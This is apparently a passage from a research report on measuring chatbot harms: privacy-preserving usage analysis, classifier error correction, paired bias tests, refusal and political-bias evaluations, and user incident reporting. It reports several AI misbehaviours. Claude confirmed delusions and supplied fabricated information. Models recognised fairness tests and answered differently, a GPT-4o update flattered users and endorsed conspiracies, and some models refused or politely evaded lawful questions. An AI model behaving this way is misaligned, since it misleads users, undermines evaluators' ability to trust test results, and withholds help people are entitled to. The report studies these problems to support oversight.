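Differential privacy replaces this kind of judgement with a mathematical limit. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a system at Google that summarises chatbot conversations under such a limit. Let *x* and *x′* be two sets of conversations that are identical except that one contains a single extra conversation. A randomised procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set *E* of possible outputs,

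Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ.

When ε and δ are small, adding or removing one conversation barely changes the probability of any result the developer publishes. If δ is negligible, including a particular conversation can make a result at most about 11% more likely when ε is 0.1, and at most about 2.7 times as likely when ε is 1. The guarantee holds whatever an attacker already knows.

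Urania protects users' privacy by adding random noise at several points. It finds the cluster centres with a noisy algorithm, adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops clusters that appear too small. A model then picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the summary receives only the most frequent keywords, so it cannot leak the text of the conversations.

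Each noisy step uses up part of the total ε, and the table shows the total for all steps, including the choice of keywords. Liu and colleagues compared Urania's topics with those found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio on the same public chats.

| Setting in the study | Total ε | Largest change in likelihood (e^ε) | Share of topics recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low privacy | 17 | 24 million times | 72% |
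| Low privacy | 14 | 1.2 million times | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 3,000 times | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 150 times | 8% |

These factors describe the worst case, and actual leakage may be far smaller. But the weaker settings guarantee very little privacy, and the strictest one loses most topics, reducing the number of clusters from about 3,700 to 300. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noisy clustering leaves out certain kinds of conversation but could not tell which. This matters for rights because the first topics to disappear could be those of a small linguistic or religious minority.

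The guarantee also covers only single conversations, and most people have many. For a user with 20 conversations in the data, the exponent can be 20 times as large. Liu and colleagues leave protecting all of a user's conversations together to future work.

Differential privacy degrades counts much less than summaries. If a developer publishes only the number of conversations that a classifier flagged, it can protect each conversation with ε = 1 by adding noise that typically shifts the total by one or two, which hardly changes a total of 1,450. A developer can therefore publish indicators with a strong privacy guarantee even if it cannot publish detailed descriptions with one.

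### Measuring a subtle effect in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) is the fullest attempt so far to count a rare and subtle effect in usage data. The researchers looked for conversations in which Claude might weaken people's control over their own beliefs and choices. That control is close to the freedom to form one's own opinions, though it is not itself one of the four rights discussed earlier. Weakening it also overlaps with harmful manipulation, which the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess.

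The researchers measured three effects. Reality distortion means a conversation could lead someone to false beliefs. Value judgement distortion means the user leaves moral judgements to the AI, for example by asking whether they are a good person. Action distortion means the user leaves personal decisions to the AI, such as what to write to a partner. A model rated each effect as none, mild, moderate or severe. For reality distortion, failing to correct a mistaken statistic was mild, supporting a questionable belief was moderate, and confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information was severe.

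The sample contained 1,499,397 conversations from consumer accounts during one week in December 2025. A small, cheap model first removed clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated these for the three effects and for four conditions that might make the effects worse: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and vulnerability. The researchers used Clio's methods to summarise what the flagged conversations had in common.

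Severe reality distortion occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe reality distortion. The other two effects were rarer at the severe level, but each still occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability. Rates varied widely by subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least one effect at a moderate or severe level, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use.

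A person labelled 50 English conversations on all seven scales to check the ratings, which gave 350 ratings to compare. Opus matched the human rating exactly in 74% of cases and came within one level in 96%. The researchers also ran both models on 5,000 conversations and found that the first model removed about 12% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

### Why users' approval is a poor guide

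Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three effects received a higher share of thumbs up than the average. A developer that used thumbs down to find harmful conversations would therefore tend to miss these. Training a model to win users' approval might also make the problem worse, but the evidence for this is weaker. When the researchers tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering replies.

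The approval figures have limits too. A user rates a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious answer. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't, which affects another of the study's results, a rise in all three effects between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise also appeared within high-risk subjects, so a shift towards those subjects cannot fully explain it. But vulnerable people may have become more likely to leave ratings, or more willing to confide in Claude. The researchers do not attribute the rise to any particular model.

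### Potential and actual harm

The study's main figures describe potential harm, because researchers can seldom tell from a conversation what a person values or what they did next. If Claude writes a breakup message, it may express exactly what the user wanted to say, or the user may regret it for years, and the request could read the same in both cases. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to a doctor's influence over a patient, which makes harm possible but does not prove that any occurred.

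The researchers searched the conversations for signs of actual harm. Some users returned to say they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Others described ending relationships or filing documents because of a conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed. The researchers found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and actual action distortion in 0.018%. They found no actual value judgement distortion, which is hard to recognise from a single chat.

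The researchers consider these figures a likely lower bound, since most people who regret something will not go back and tell the chatbot. That is reasonable for missed cases, but false alarms would inflate the figures. The researchers had only a handful of confirmed examples for refining this part of the classification, so it is uncertain whether the figures are too low or too high.

### The arithmetic of rare events

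When an effect is rare, most of the conversations that even an excellent classifier flags can be false alarms. Suppose 500 of a million conversations, or 1 in 2,000, contain the effect. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% correctly flags 90% of those, or 450. If its specificity is 99.9%, it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,500, or about 1,000. Only 31% of the roughly 1,450 flagged conversations contain the effect. A developer that reported the flagged share as the rate would put it at 1 in 690, almost three times the true rate.

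The developer can correct for this if it knows how often the classifier errs. Let *p* be the true prevalence, *q* the share of conversations flagged, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. The flagged share consists of true cases that the classifier caught and other conversations that it flagged by mistake:

*q* = *Se* · *p* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

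In the example, *q* is 0.00145, so *p* is 0.00045 / 0.899, or 0.0005, which is the correct 1 in 2,000. The next table shows how the estimate changes if the developer's values for sensitivity or specificity are slightly wrong.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Estimated cases per million |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.95% | 1,056 |
| 90% | 99.9% (correct) | 500 |
| 80% | 99.9% | 563 |
| 90% | 99.85% | −56 |

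An error of ten percentage points in sensitivity changes the estimate by about an eighth, but an error of only 0.05 points in specificity doubles it or pushes it below zero. The estimate can turn negative because a classifier with a specificity of 99.85% would produce about 1,500 false alarms, more than all the flags observed. A developer that believed its classifier had this specificity could not distinguish the rate from zero.

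To measure specificity precisely enough to tell 99.9% from 99.85%, reviewers would need to check roughly 15,000 conversations that do not contain the effect. They can avoid most of this work by reading a random sample of the flagged conversations instead. If they read 300 of the 1,450 and found that 31% contained the effect, the developer could estimate the total at between about 415 and 585 cases, assuming the 90% sensitivity is correct. But reviewers would then be reading the conversations most likely to contain a crisis or a secret, so the developer would need the users' permission or some other strong justification.

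### What the correction means for the 0.076%

The rates in *Who's in Charge?* are shares of conversations that the models flagged, and the validation does not provide the specificity needed to correct them for false positives. The 0.076% rate corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. Screening limits false positives because Opus rated only the 110,233 conversations that passed the first model. But if Opus had wrongly rated about 1% of those as severe, these errors alone would account for the whole figure.

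Fifty labelled conversations cannot rule that out. If a classifier makes no false alarms in *n* conversations without the effect, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, which is 6% for 50 conversations. Most disagreements with the human labeller were also by a single level, which is enough to turn a moderate case into a severe one. The 0.076% may be about right, but the study cannot confirm it, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise. The contrast between 8% for relationships and under 1% for software is more reliable, because a false-alarm rate of 1% could not explain a gap that large unless errors were much more common in personal conversations.

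Changes over time are easier to measure than absolute rates, provided the classifier's error rates stay the same. If the true number of cases in the earlier example doubled from 500 to 1,000 per million, flags would rise from about 1,450 to 1,900. The developer would see an increase of only 31%, but would be right that cases had risen. A new version of the model can distort this comparison if its writing style triggers more false alarms.

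Classifier errors can also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose a harm occurs in 500 of every million conversations in both English and Amharic, but the classifier's specificity is 99.9% in English and 99.8% in Amharic. It will flag about 1,450 English conversations per million and 2,450 Amharic ones. A developer might report this difference as unequal treatment, so it needs to validate the classifier separately in each language. Sharma and colleagues validated theirs only in English.

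Clio can also miss rare harms in small samples, because it leaves out clusters below a minimum size. With a minimum of 50, the example Annamalai and colleagues give, a harm that occurs in 1 in 2,000 conversations would only just qualify in a sample of 100,000, and only if all 50 cases landed in the same cluster. If k-means split them between two clusters, the harm would not appear in the results.

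### What usage data leaves out

These studies miss many of the conversations with the greatest consequences for other people because Anthropic excludes its business customers, including companies that build Claude into their own software through the API. An employer that screens thousands of CVs is more likely to use a business service than a personal account. Anthropic might therefore study recruitment from the chats of small shopkeepers and conclude that Claude is rarely used for it. Anthropic could negotiate permission to count certain effects with the business customers whose data it holds. Others have agreements under which it keeps no data, so the counting would have to take place during processing or in the customer's own systems.

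Privately run copies of open-weight models leave the developer no records, so they can distort comparisons as well as totals. If a developer tightens the restrictions on its own chatbot and some users move to a private copy of another model, the rate of harm in the developer's logs will fall even if those users are no better off.

Even for the developer's own users, usage data does not show what happens after a chat ends. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they could not see whether someone came back a week later in worse trouble. Linking a person's conversations over months would help, but it would also create a detailed history of their life.

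Third parties appear in the logs only as someone else describes them. In the same study, reality distortion most often concerned what another person thought or felt. Claude also called some users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". The logs can show how often Claude does this, but not whether the description was fair or whether the partner lost a home or contact with a child as a result.

Developers rarely know users' ethnicity, religion or disability, so they cannot simply compare outcomes between groups. They can infer some traits from language or names, as studies of name bias in real usage do, but doing so for millions of people creates a new collection of sensitive data.

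### Keeping logs or deleting them

Monitoring for harm can violate users' privacy, even if its purpose is to protect their rights. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action, alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy and that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. The suit concerns human review of chats, which a developer needs in order to validate a classifier. Having a model do most of the review reduces the number of people who see a chat, but the developer must still store the chat and process it for a purpose the user may not expect.

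A copyright case shows how hard it is to decide which logs a developer should keep. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI and want ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how it used their articles. AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 they asked a federal judge in Manhattan to penalise OpenAI, alleging that it "chose obstruction" over releasing data. OpenAI called the allegations false and said it was defending the privacy of people who have nothing to do with the case. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the publishers also accuse OpenAI of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search them.

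The dispute also covers how much OpenAI should hand over and in what form. *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the publishers first sought 120 million conversations and OpenAI negotiated this down to 20 million. The sample was reportedly so heavily redacted that the court considered it unusable. The publishers allege that OpenAI already had, and was using internally, about 78 million de-identified conversations. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 2 November the case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling.

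An investigator looking for discrimination or privacy leaks would face the same difficulty. Heavy redaction can remove the names and details that reveal unequal treatment, while light redaction may leave enough to identify the user, as Annamalai and colleagues showed with little more than an age, a gender and a symptom. Differential privacy does not resolve this conflict because it limits what people can learn from published results but does not protect the stored conversations.

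How long a developer needs to keep logs depends on what it wants to find out. Sharma and colleagues needed only one week of conversations to estimate current rates. To measure trends, they had to use rated conversations, because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. A developer could measure trends in ordinary conversations by running its classifier on them every week, saving the counts and deleting the text on schedule. When it replaces the classifier, it can run the old and new versions on the same week's conversations to help it compare counts from before and after the change.

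However, counts can't measure a harm that nobody thought to look for. If journalists discover in October that a model has been giving out home addresses since March, a developer that deleted the text cannot count the leaks. It also cannot find the people whose addresses the model revealed, although they may need to know urgently. A developer could keep a small random sample of the text for longer, with strict limits on access, to estimate how many people were affected, but it still couldn't warn most of them.

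## Testing the live model for privacy leaks, unequal treatment and restricted speech

Usage data show how a model answered the people who wrote to it, but not how it would have answered the same question from someone else. Evidence of unequal treatment depends on that comparison, which investigators can make by sending the released model questions they have written and changing one detail at a time. Anyone with an account can do this without seeing other people's conversations, although the developer's terms of use may forbid such testing.

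### Testing the product, and testing it again

A test result applies to one version of one product. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to invite job applicants to a phone interview. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for applicants with typically White names. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, favoured typically Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4 mini, from 2026, showed no significant gap. An employer that had adjusted its process to offset GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias would have made GPT-4o mini's bias worse by keeping that adjustment.

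The system prompt, a deployer's standing instructions to the model, can change the result too. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), researchers told models to act as unbiased linguistic analysts and compared how they responded to African American English and to standard American English. On a ten-point scale of bias, the instruction cut Claude Haiku's gap between the two dialects from 2.03 to 0.67 but widened Llama 3.2's from 1.19 to 1.47. A deployer that switches models therefore needs to retest its system prompt.

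Companies also add training and moderation filters to the models behind their chatbots. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, therefore tested a finished product, Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus. Rufus gave lower-quality answers to questions in minoritised dialects of English, and typing errors widened the gap. Anyone who can send a chatbot questions can use this method.

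Memory can also change a chatbot's answers, because the chatbot may carry over a user's name or interests from earlier conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT has much less gender bias than all of us* reports that ChatGPT's memory feature appeared to increase gender bias in a 2024 OpenAI study. If a tester sends 500 CVs from one account with memory on, the later answers may depend on the earlier CVs.

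A developer can allow for all this by sending the model the same questions after every update, from fresh accounts, with memory and web search both on and off. It should keep some of the questions out of its training data, or a later version may have learned the expected answers.

### How a paired test works

In a paired test, an investigator sends two requests that differ in a single feature, such as an applicant's name, and compares the answers. Economists have long studied employers this way, by answering job advertisements with fictitious applications that list identical qualifications under different names, so that qualifications cannot explain a difference in treatment. A single pair proves little, because a model may answer the same request differently the second time. The investigator needs many pairs, and can send some requests twice without changes to see how much the answers vary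 by chance.

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) used paired tests to study what the company calls first-person fairness, meaning fairness to the person using a chatbot rather than to someone the chatbot helps to judge. The researchers used millions of real requests to study how ChatGPT's answer to the same request changed with the user's name. To avoid reading the chats, they had another model, GPT-4o, judge whether the differences reflected harmful stereotypes. The study covered 66 tasks in nine domains, six models, two genders and four ethnic groups.

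Answer quality did not vary with the user's name. Harmful stereotypes appeared in around 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% in some domains with older models. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT is judging you based on your name*, gender stereotyping was most common in entertainment and art. The Decoder reports that storytelling had the highest rate of any single task, at 2% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and that ethnic bias was strongest in travel questions. OpenAI has since added the method to its standard evaluations.

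These rates depend heavily on the judge. GPT-4o's ratings matched those of human raters more than 90% of the time on gender but less often on ethnicity, so its lower rates for ethnic stereotypes may partly reflect cases it missed. Some differences are also hard to classify. Users with female-sounding names more often received stories about female characters, which some of them may have liked. A judge that reads one pair at a time also cannot detect a bias that exists only on average. If a chatbot usually advises men to ask for a salary of $100,000 and women for $98,000, neither answer looks like a stereotype, so the investigator has to combine the results of all the pairs to find the difference.

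### From answer pairs to a confidence interval

Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo for unequal treatment using about 6,000 real US job advertisements, creating four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in their names. The model assessed one applicant at a time and answered yes or no.

| Applicant with White name | Applicant with Black name | Pairs |
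|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 953 |
| No | Yes | 443 |
| Same answer for both | Same answer for both | 22,628 |
| **Total** | | **24,024** |

Let *n* be the number of pairs, *b* the number in which only the White-named applicant got a yes, and *c* the number in which only the Black-named applicant did. The estimated gap is

(*b* − *c*) / *n* = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points.

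The standard error, which describes how much such an estimate typically varies from sample to sample, is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n* = √(1,396 − 10.8) / 24,024 = 0.00155.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.82 to 2.43 points, or 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Zero is far outside this range, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but each advertisement appears in four pairs. To allow for this, Gao and colleagues redrew their sample of advertisements at random 2,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. The resulting interval was the same, so the overlap made little difference here.

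Pairing makes the estimate much more precise. If about half of the applicants had received a yes and the researchers had treated all 48,048 answers as unrelated, the standard error would have been about 0.46 points, three times as large as with pairing.

The interval accounts only for chance in which advertisements and applicants entered the sample. The researchers also chose one wording, one list of names and a one-word answer format, and other choices could move the estimate well outside the interval.

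### What the newest hiring and pay tests found

None of the 13 newer models in the same study significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Most of the newer models also favoured women over men. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models and suspect that changes in developers' training methods caused it. The results for newer models are solid, but the evidence for a reversal is weaker because GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only older model in the study.

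In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medical care to five recent models. None of their 36 planned comparisons between ethnic groups remained significant after correction. The models rated job applicants with Black names 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference too small to pass the corrected threshold but in the same direction as Gao and colleagues' results. Recent models seem to treat the names in these tests almost alike, and any slight preference tends to favour Black applicants.

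A model that treats candidates equally in hiring may still give them unequal advice about pay. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked four models 80,000 times what salary a job candidate should aim for. The candidates had the same qualifications and differed only in first name and pronouns. Every model recommended lower targets for women. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B the smallest, at $1,594.

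The models also ranked 25 terms that a candidate might negotiate. They ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and share options and relocation help higher for men, although no prompt mentioned children or a wish for flexible hours. In an earlier experiment with open-ended questions, 80% of the recommendations to negotiate childcare support went to women. Such advice can seem considerate to the woman who receives it, and she has no way of knowing what a man would have been told.

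Three of these models also appear in Gao and colleagues' study. Llama 3.3 70B favoured women when screening applicants but advised them to ask for lower salaries than men. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no significant gender gap in screening but also gave women lower salary targets. A developer that tested only CV screening would have missed the bias in all three models' pay advice.

### When the model recognises the test

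Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the most obvious form of paired test can produce a worthless result. When they gave models four identical applications under names from four ethnic groups and asked for a ranking, the models returned a tie every time. The result was the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked an open-ended question about what such requests were for, the models described 89% of them as tests of fairness or bias. A developer could report these ties as perfect equality, but they don't show how the models rank real applicants, whose CVs are never identical.

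The researchers disguised the test by giving the four applicants in each ranking different qualifications. Across all rankings, each ethnic group appeared equally often at every level of quality and in every position on the list, so any remaining difference had to come from the names. Only 2% of the models' own descriptions now mentioned fairness or bias. To check that the test could detect bias, the researchers added some to the medical rankings. When they added a gap of 0.5 places, they measured 0.48. Their estimates for gaps of 0.1 places or less were too uncertain to rule out zero.

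Applicants at the top of the list gained 0.11 places, about the same as the largest effect the researchers found for ethnicity. A tester who always lists the White applicant first could easily mistake this advantage for racial bias.

The researchers nearly made a similar mistake. Rewording the instructions seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points, but the two groups had different applications in that part of the test. When the researchers compared the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01 points.

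### Dialect as a signal

Names are a weak signal of identity, and a model that treats names equally may still respond differently depending on how someone writes. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models scored tweets for traits such as intelligence and sophistication. When the tweets were scored one at a time, those in African American English received the lowest sophistication score 2,576 more times than those in standard American English. The difference rose to 4,211 when the models scored the two versions side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran found that side-by-side comparison had no such effect with names, so a test based on names cannot rule out dialect bias.

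Dialect tests can mislead because it is hard to change a text's dialect and nothing else. Harvey and colleagues examined a collection of tweets in African American English that researchers had paid online workers to rewrite in standard English. The workers also made the tweets more formal, and over 10% of the originals contained more swear words than their rewrites. A model that scores the original lower may be reacting to the swearing. Harvey and colleagues recommend producing new questions that have the same meaning in each dialect and suit the product under test.

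### When nobody knows which group users belong to

Testers who invent applicants decide which group each one belongs to, but the most reliable way to learn a real user's group is to ask. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) used a public collection of 8,011 chatbot conversations from 1,396 people who had reported their own gender, ethnicity, age and religion. The researchers added the same question to the end of each conversation and compared the answers. The questions covered medical symptoms, legal rights, eligibility for US benefits, politically charged facts and salaries, and the correct answer never depended on who was asking.

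Both models in the study, Llama 3 and Qwen3, gave different answers depending on the user's identity in all five areas. In some areas, the answers to more than half of the questions differed significantly between Black and White users or between women and men. That share probably overstates how often answers to ordinary questions change, because the researchers chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain. The conversations may also have differed in subject as well as style, which could explain some of the effect.

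Unlike the models in Born and colleagues' study, these two recommended higher salaries for women than for men. The two studies used different models and questions, and Kearney and colleagues signalled gender through real conversations instead of names. Neither result can be taken as a measure of gender bias in pay advice in general.

Biased legal answers could also affect due process, because people who cannot afford a lawyer may rely on them when deciding whether to go to court. Harašta and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Gender Bias in LLMs*, using questions about shared parenting under Czech family law.

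If a developer cannot ask its users, it may guess their group from their names, which blurs the comparison. Suppose that a share *u* of the people classified as group A really belong to A, a share *v* of those classified as group B really belong to B, and everyone belongs to one or the other. If the errors have nothing to do with how the model treats people, then

measured gap = (*u* + *v* − 1) × true gap.

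If *u* is 80% and *v* is 95%, the factor is 0.75, so a true gap of 4 points appears as 3. The developer can correct for this by dividing the measured gap by 0.75, provided it has checked *u* and *v* against people's own answers.

However, the errors often do affect treatment. If a model marks down only people with distinctively Black names, it treats Black users with other names like White users, and the guess is likely to misclassify these Black users. The measured gap then describes people with distinctive names and exaggerates the effect on Black users as a whole. Paired tests have the same limitation because researchers choose names that strongly signal a group. Vohra and Ravikiran note that names also suggest social class, so a gap between two names may not be entirely due to ethnicity.

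### Measuring refusals and political slant

To test for restrictions on freedom of expression, a tester can count wrongful refusals, in which the model declines or evades a lawful question without good reason. The tester can also send paired requests from opposing political sides and compare how fully the model helps each one. Anthropic has used such pairs to assess its models since February 2025. Both tests should cover many topics, and speakers of each language should check that the translations are equally blunt. Testers should keep the results separate for each topic and language, because an overall refusal rate of 1% could come entirely from one topic that the model never discusses in Turkish.

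OpenAI published its own evaluation of ChatGPT in October 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A model, GPT-5 thinking, scored the answers from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint;
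- amplifying the slant of the question;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side when the user did not ask for that;
- refusing a political question without a valid reason.

The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias. Most bias appeared in answers to charged questions, and strongly liberal questions had the largest effect. Refusals were rare. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias.

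That last figure is a share of all responses, and most conversations are not about politics. If 1% of responses were political, a rate of 0.01% overall would mean that 1% of the political responses were biased. The figure could also be low because the grader missed biased answers, though not because of false alarms, which would have raised it. If the grader missed half of the biased answers, the true rate would be twice as high. The evaluation covered only text in US English and left out answers that used web search.

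The choice of grader also affects the results. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compared Claude's grades with GPT-5's on 250 prompts and found that the two disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed even though one of them sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked. OpenAI gave its grader different instructions, so its evaluation may not have had this problem. Polite evasion restricts the information users receive, so a grader that rates it as neutral will undercount refusals.

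Independent studies have found more bias, though none repeats OpenAI's measurement. Harrison (2025) describes research by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors from five months before OpenAI's evaluation. Both Republicans and Democrats in that research perceived a left-leaning slant in models' answers on contentious topics. This result and OpenAI's estimate could both be correct, because the participants judged only political answers and applied their own idea of neutrality. Kearney and colleagues found that older users were more likely to get conservative answers to factual questions and younger users liberal ones.

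Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, tested whether refusals also depend on who is asking. They collected more than 24,000 answers on gender, race, religion and politics from two small open-weight models. The models refused more often when the user was described as Black, and almost never when the instruction was in African American or Singaporean English. But answers to the dialect instructions also tended to be more negative, particularly about politics and religion. The researchers wrote the dialect instructions themselves, with a model's help, so real speakers might get different results. OpenAI's test could not detect these differences because it varied only the political slant of the questions.

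### Editorial choices and state restrictions

OpenAI counts a refusal on a political topic as biased only if the Model Spec, the company's own rules for its models, gives no valid reason for refusing. The evaluation therefore measures how well ChatGPT follows those rules. If the rules are too restrictive, the refusals they require won't count as biased. An outside tester can avoid this problem by using human rights standards to decide which questions the model should answer, and publishing the list before the test.

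A state may also require a company to restrict what its model says. Thai law, for example, punishes insults to the monarchy with prison. If a chatbot refuses to discuss criticism of the king, a tester can ask the same question in Thai and English, from inside and outside Thailand. If it refuses in both languages, but only inside the country, this suggests the company is complying with local law. Refusals in Thai regardless of location suggest that the cause is the model's training or a language-specific filter. If the weights are public, the tester can also run a private copy and ask it the same question. If the copy answers and the company's service refuses, the restriction is probably in the service.

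These comparisons can identify a restriction but not the reason for it, since a cautious company may block more than the law demands. To attribute a refusal to a state, an investigator needs the law or order itself, or the developer's account of the demands it has received. The distinction matters because a state has to justify its restriction under human rights law, while a company that refuses voluntarily is responsible for its own policy.

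### Privacy leaks and inferred traits

A privacy test has to distinguish answers based on information about a person from lucky guesses. Suppose 200 volunteers tell a tester which city they live in, and the model names the right city for 30 of them. Some of those answers will be lucky guesses, because many people live in large cities. The tester can estimate how many by comparing each answer with the city of another volunteer chosen at random. If 12 answers match, then for about 18 of the 30 volunteers, or 9% of all 200, the correct answer reflects information the model had or found about the person.

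The volunteers must consent, and the tester should ask ordinary questions that a neighbour or employer might ask. The tester should count wrong answers separately, because a false claim that someone has a criminal record can do as much damage as a true one. Running the test with and without web search shows whether the information came from the model or from a page it looked up, which affects how the developer can fix the leak.

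A model can also infer traits that nobody has told it. To measure this, a tester can give it ordinary text by people who have reported their age or ethnicity and see how often it guesses those traits correctly. The result means little without a baseline, because if 60% of the writers are women, a model that always guesses "woman" is right 60% of the time.

Kearney and colleagues describe earlier experiments that detected an author's age and gender in models' internal calculations, but those experiments did not establish how often this happens in real conversations. Their own results provide indirect evidence that it matters, because when a model's advice about a symptom varies with the ethnicity of the person asking, something in the conversation correlated with ethnicity has influenced the answer. This does not prove that the model identified anyone's ethnicity, and it does not measure how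 often data leaks. But the users had not chosen to include this information in their questions, and they could not see that it had changed the answers.

### From a gap in answers to a harm

A gap in answers harms people only if they act on the answers. In Born and colleagues' study, the average difference in salary targets between men and women was $5,820. A woman loses money only if she asks for advice, reveals her gender, adopts the lower target and faces an employer that would have paid more. If one in five women who asked adopted the target and employers would have paid half of the difference, the average loss per woman who asked would be $582. Born and colleagues measured neither share, and they say that establishing career effects would require evidence of people's behaviour over time.

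People who use a model's answers can reduce its bias or add to it. Raman and colleagues point out that decision-makers differ in how sceptical they are of AI and how much freedom they have to disagree with it. A recruiter might follow the model's ratings only when they confirm the recruiter's own prejudice. When a benefits office or an employer uses a system internally, outsiders cannot test even the model's part in the decision, because they cannot send the model requests or see its instructions.

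People can also suffer unequal harm when a model gives everyone the same answer. Suppose a chatbot tells every user that they have 60 days to appeal against a benefit refusal, when the real limit is 30. A paired test would show no gap. But people with a lawyer would learn the correct deadline in time, and many of the others would lose their right to appeal.

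## Collecting reports from affected people and testing them for patterns

Investigators can test only for problems they have thought of. Nobody is likely to test whether a chatbot gives the wrong deadline for appealing against a benefit refusal, for example, but a woman who misses the real deadline because of it will soon discover the error. Individual reports, such as her account of what happened, are still needed alongside automated monitoring. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

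One report proves little. A woman who reports that a chatbot gave her wrong information about a benefit may have misread the answer or asked about a different benefit. Even if she is right, the chatbot may have made the mistake only once. A person who suspects discrimination also has no other cases to compare with their own. An organisation that collects many reports can compare them, but it needs a way to tell a pattern from a coincidence.

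### How users exposed a faulty update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, ChatGPT's users found a serious fault that OpenAI had missed. On 24 and 25 April, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) recounts how people posted examples on social media in which the model endorsed conspiracy theories or encouraged users to stop taking their medication.

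According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted five days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific evaluation for sycophancy and relied on the positive results. The update also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

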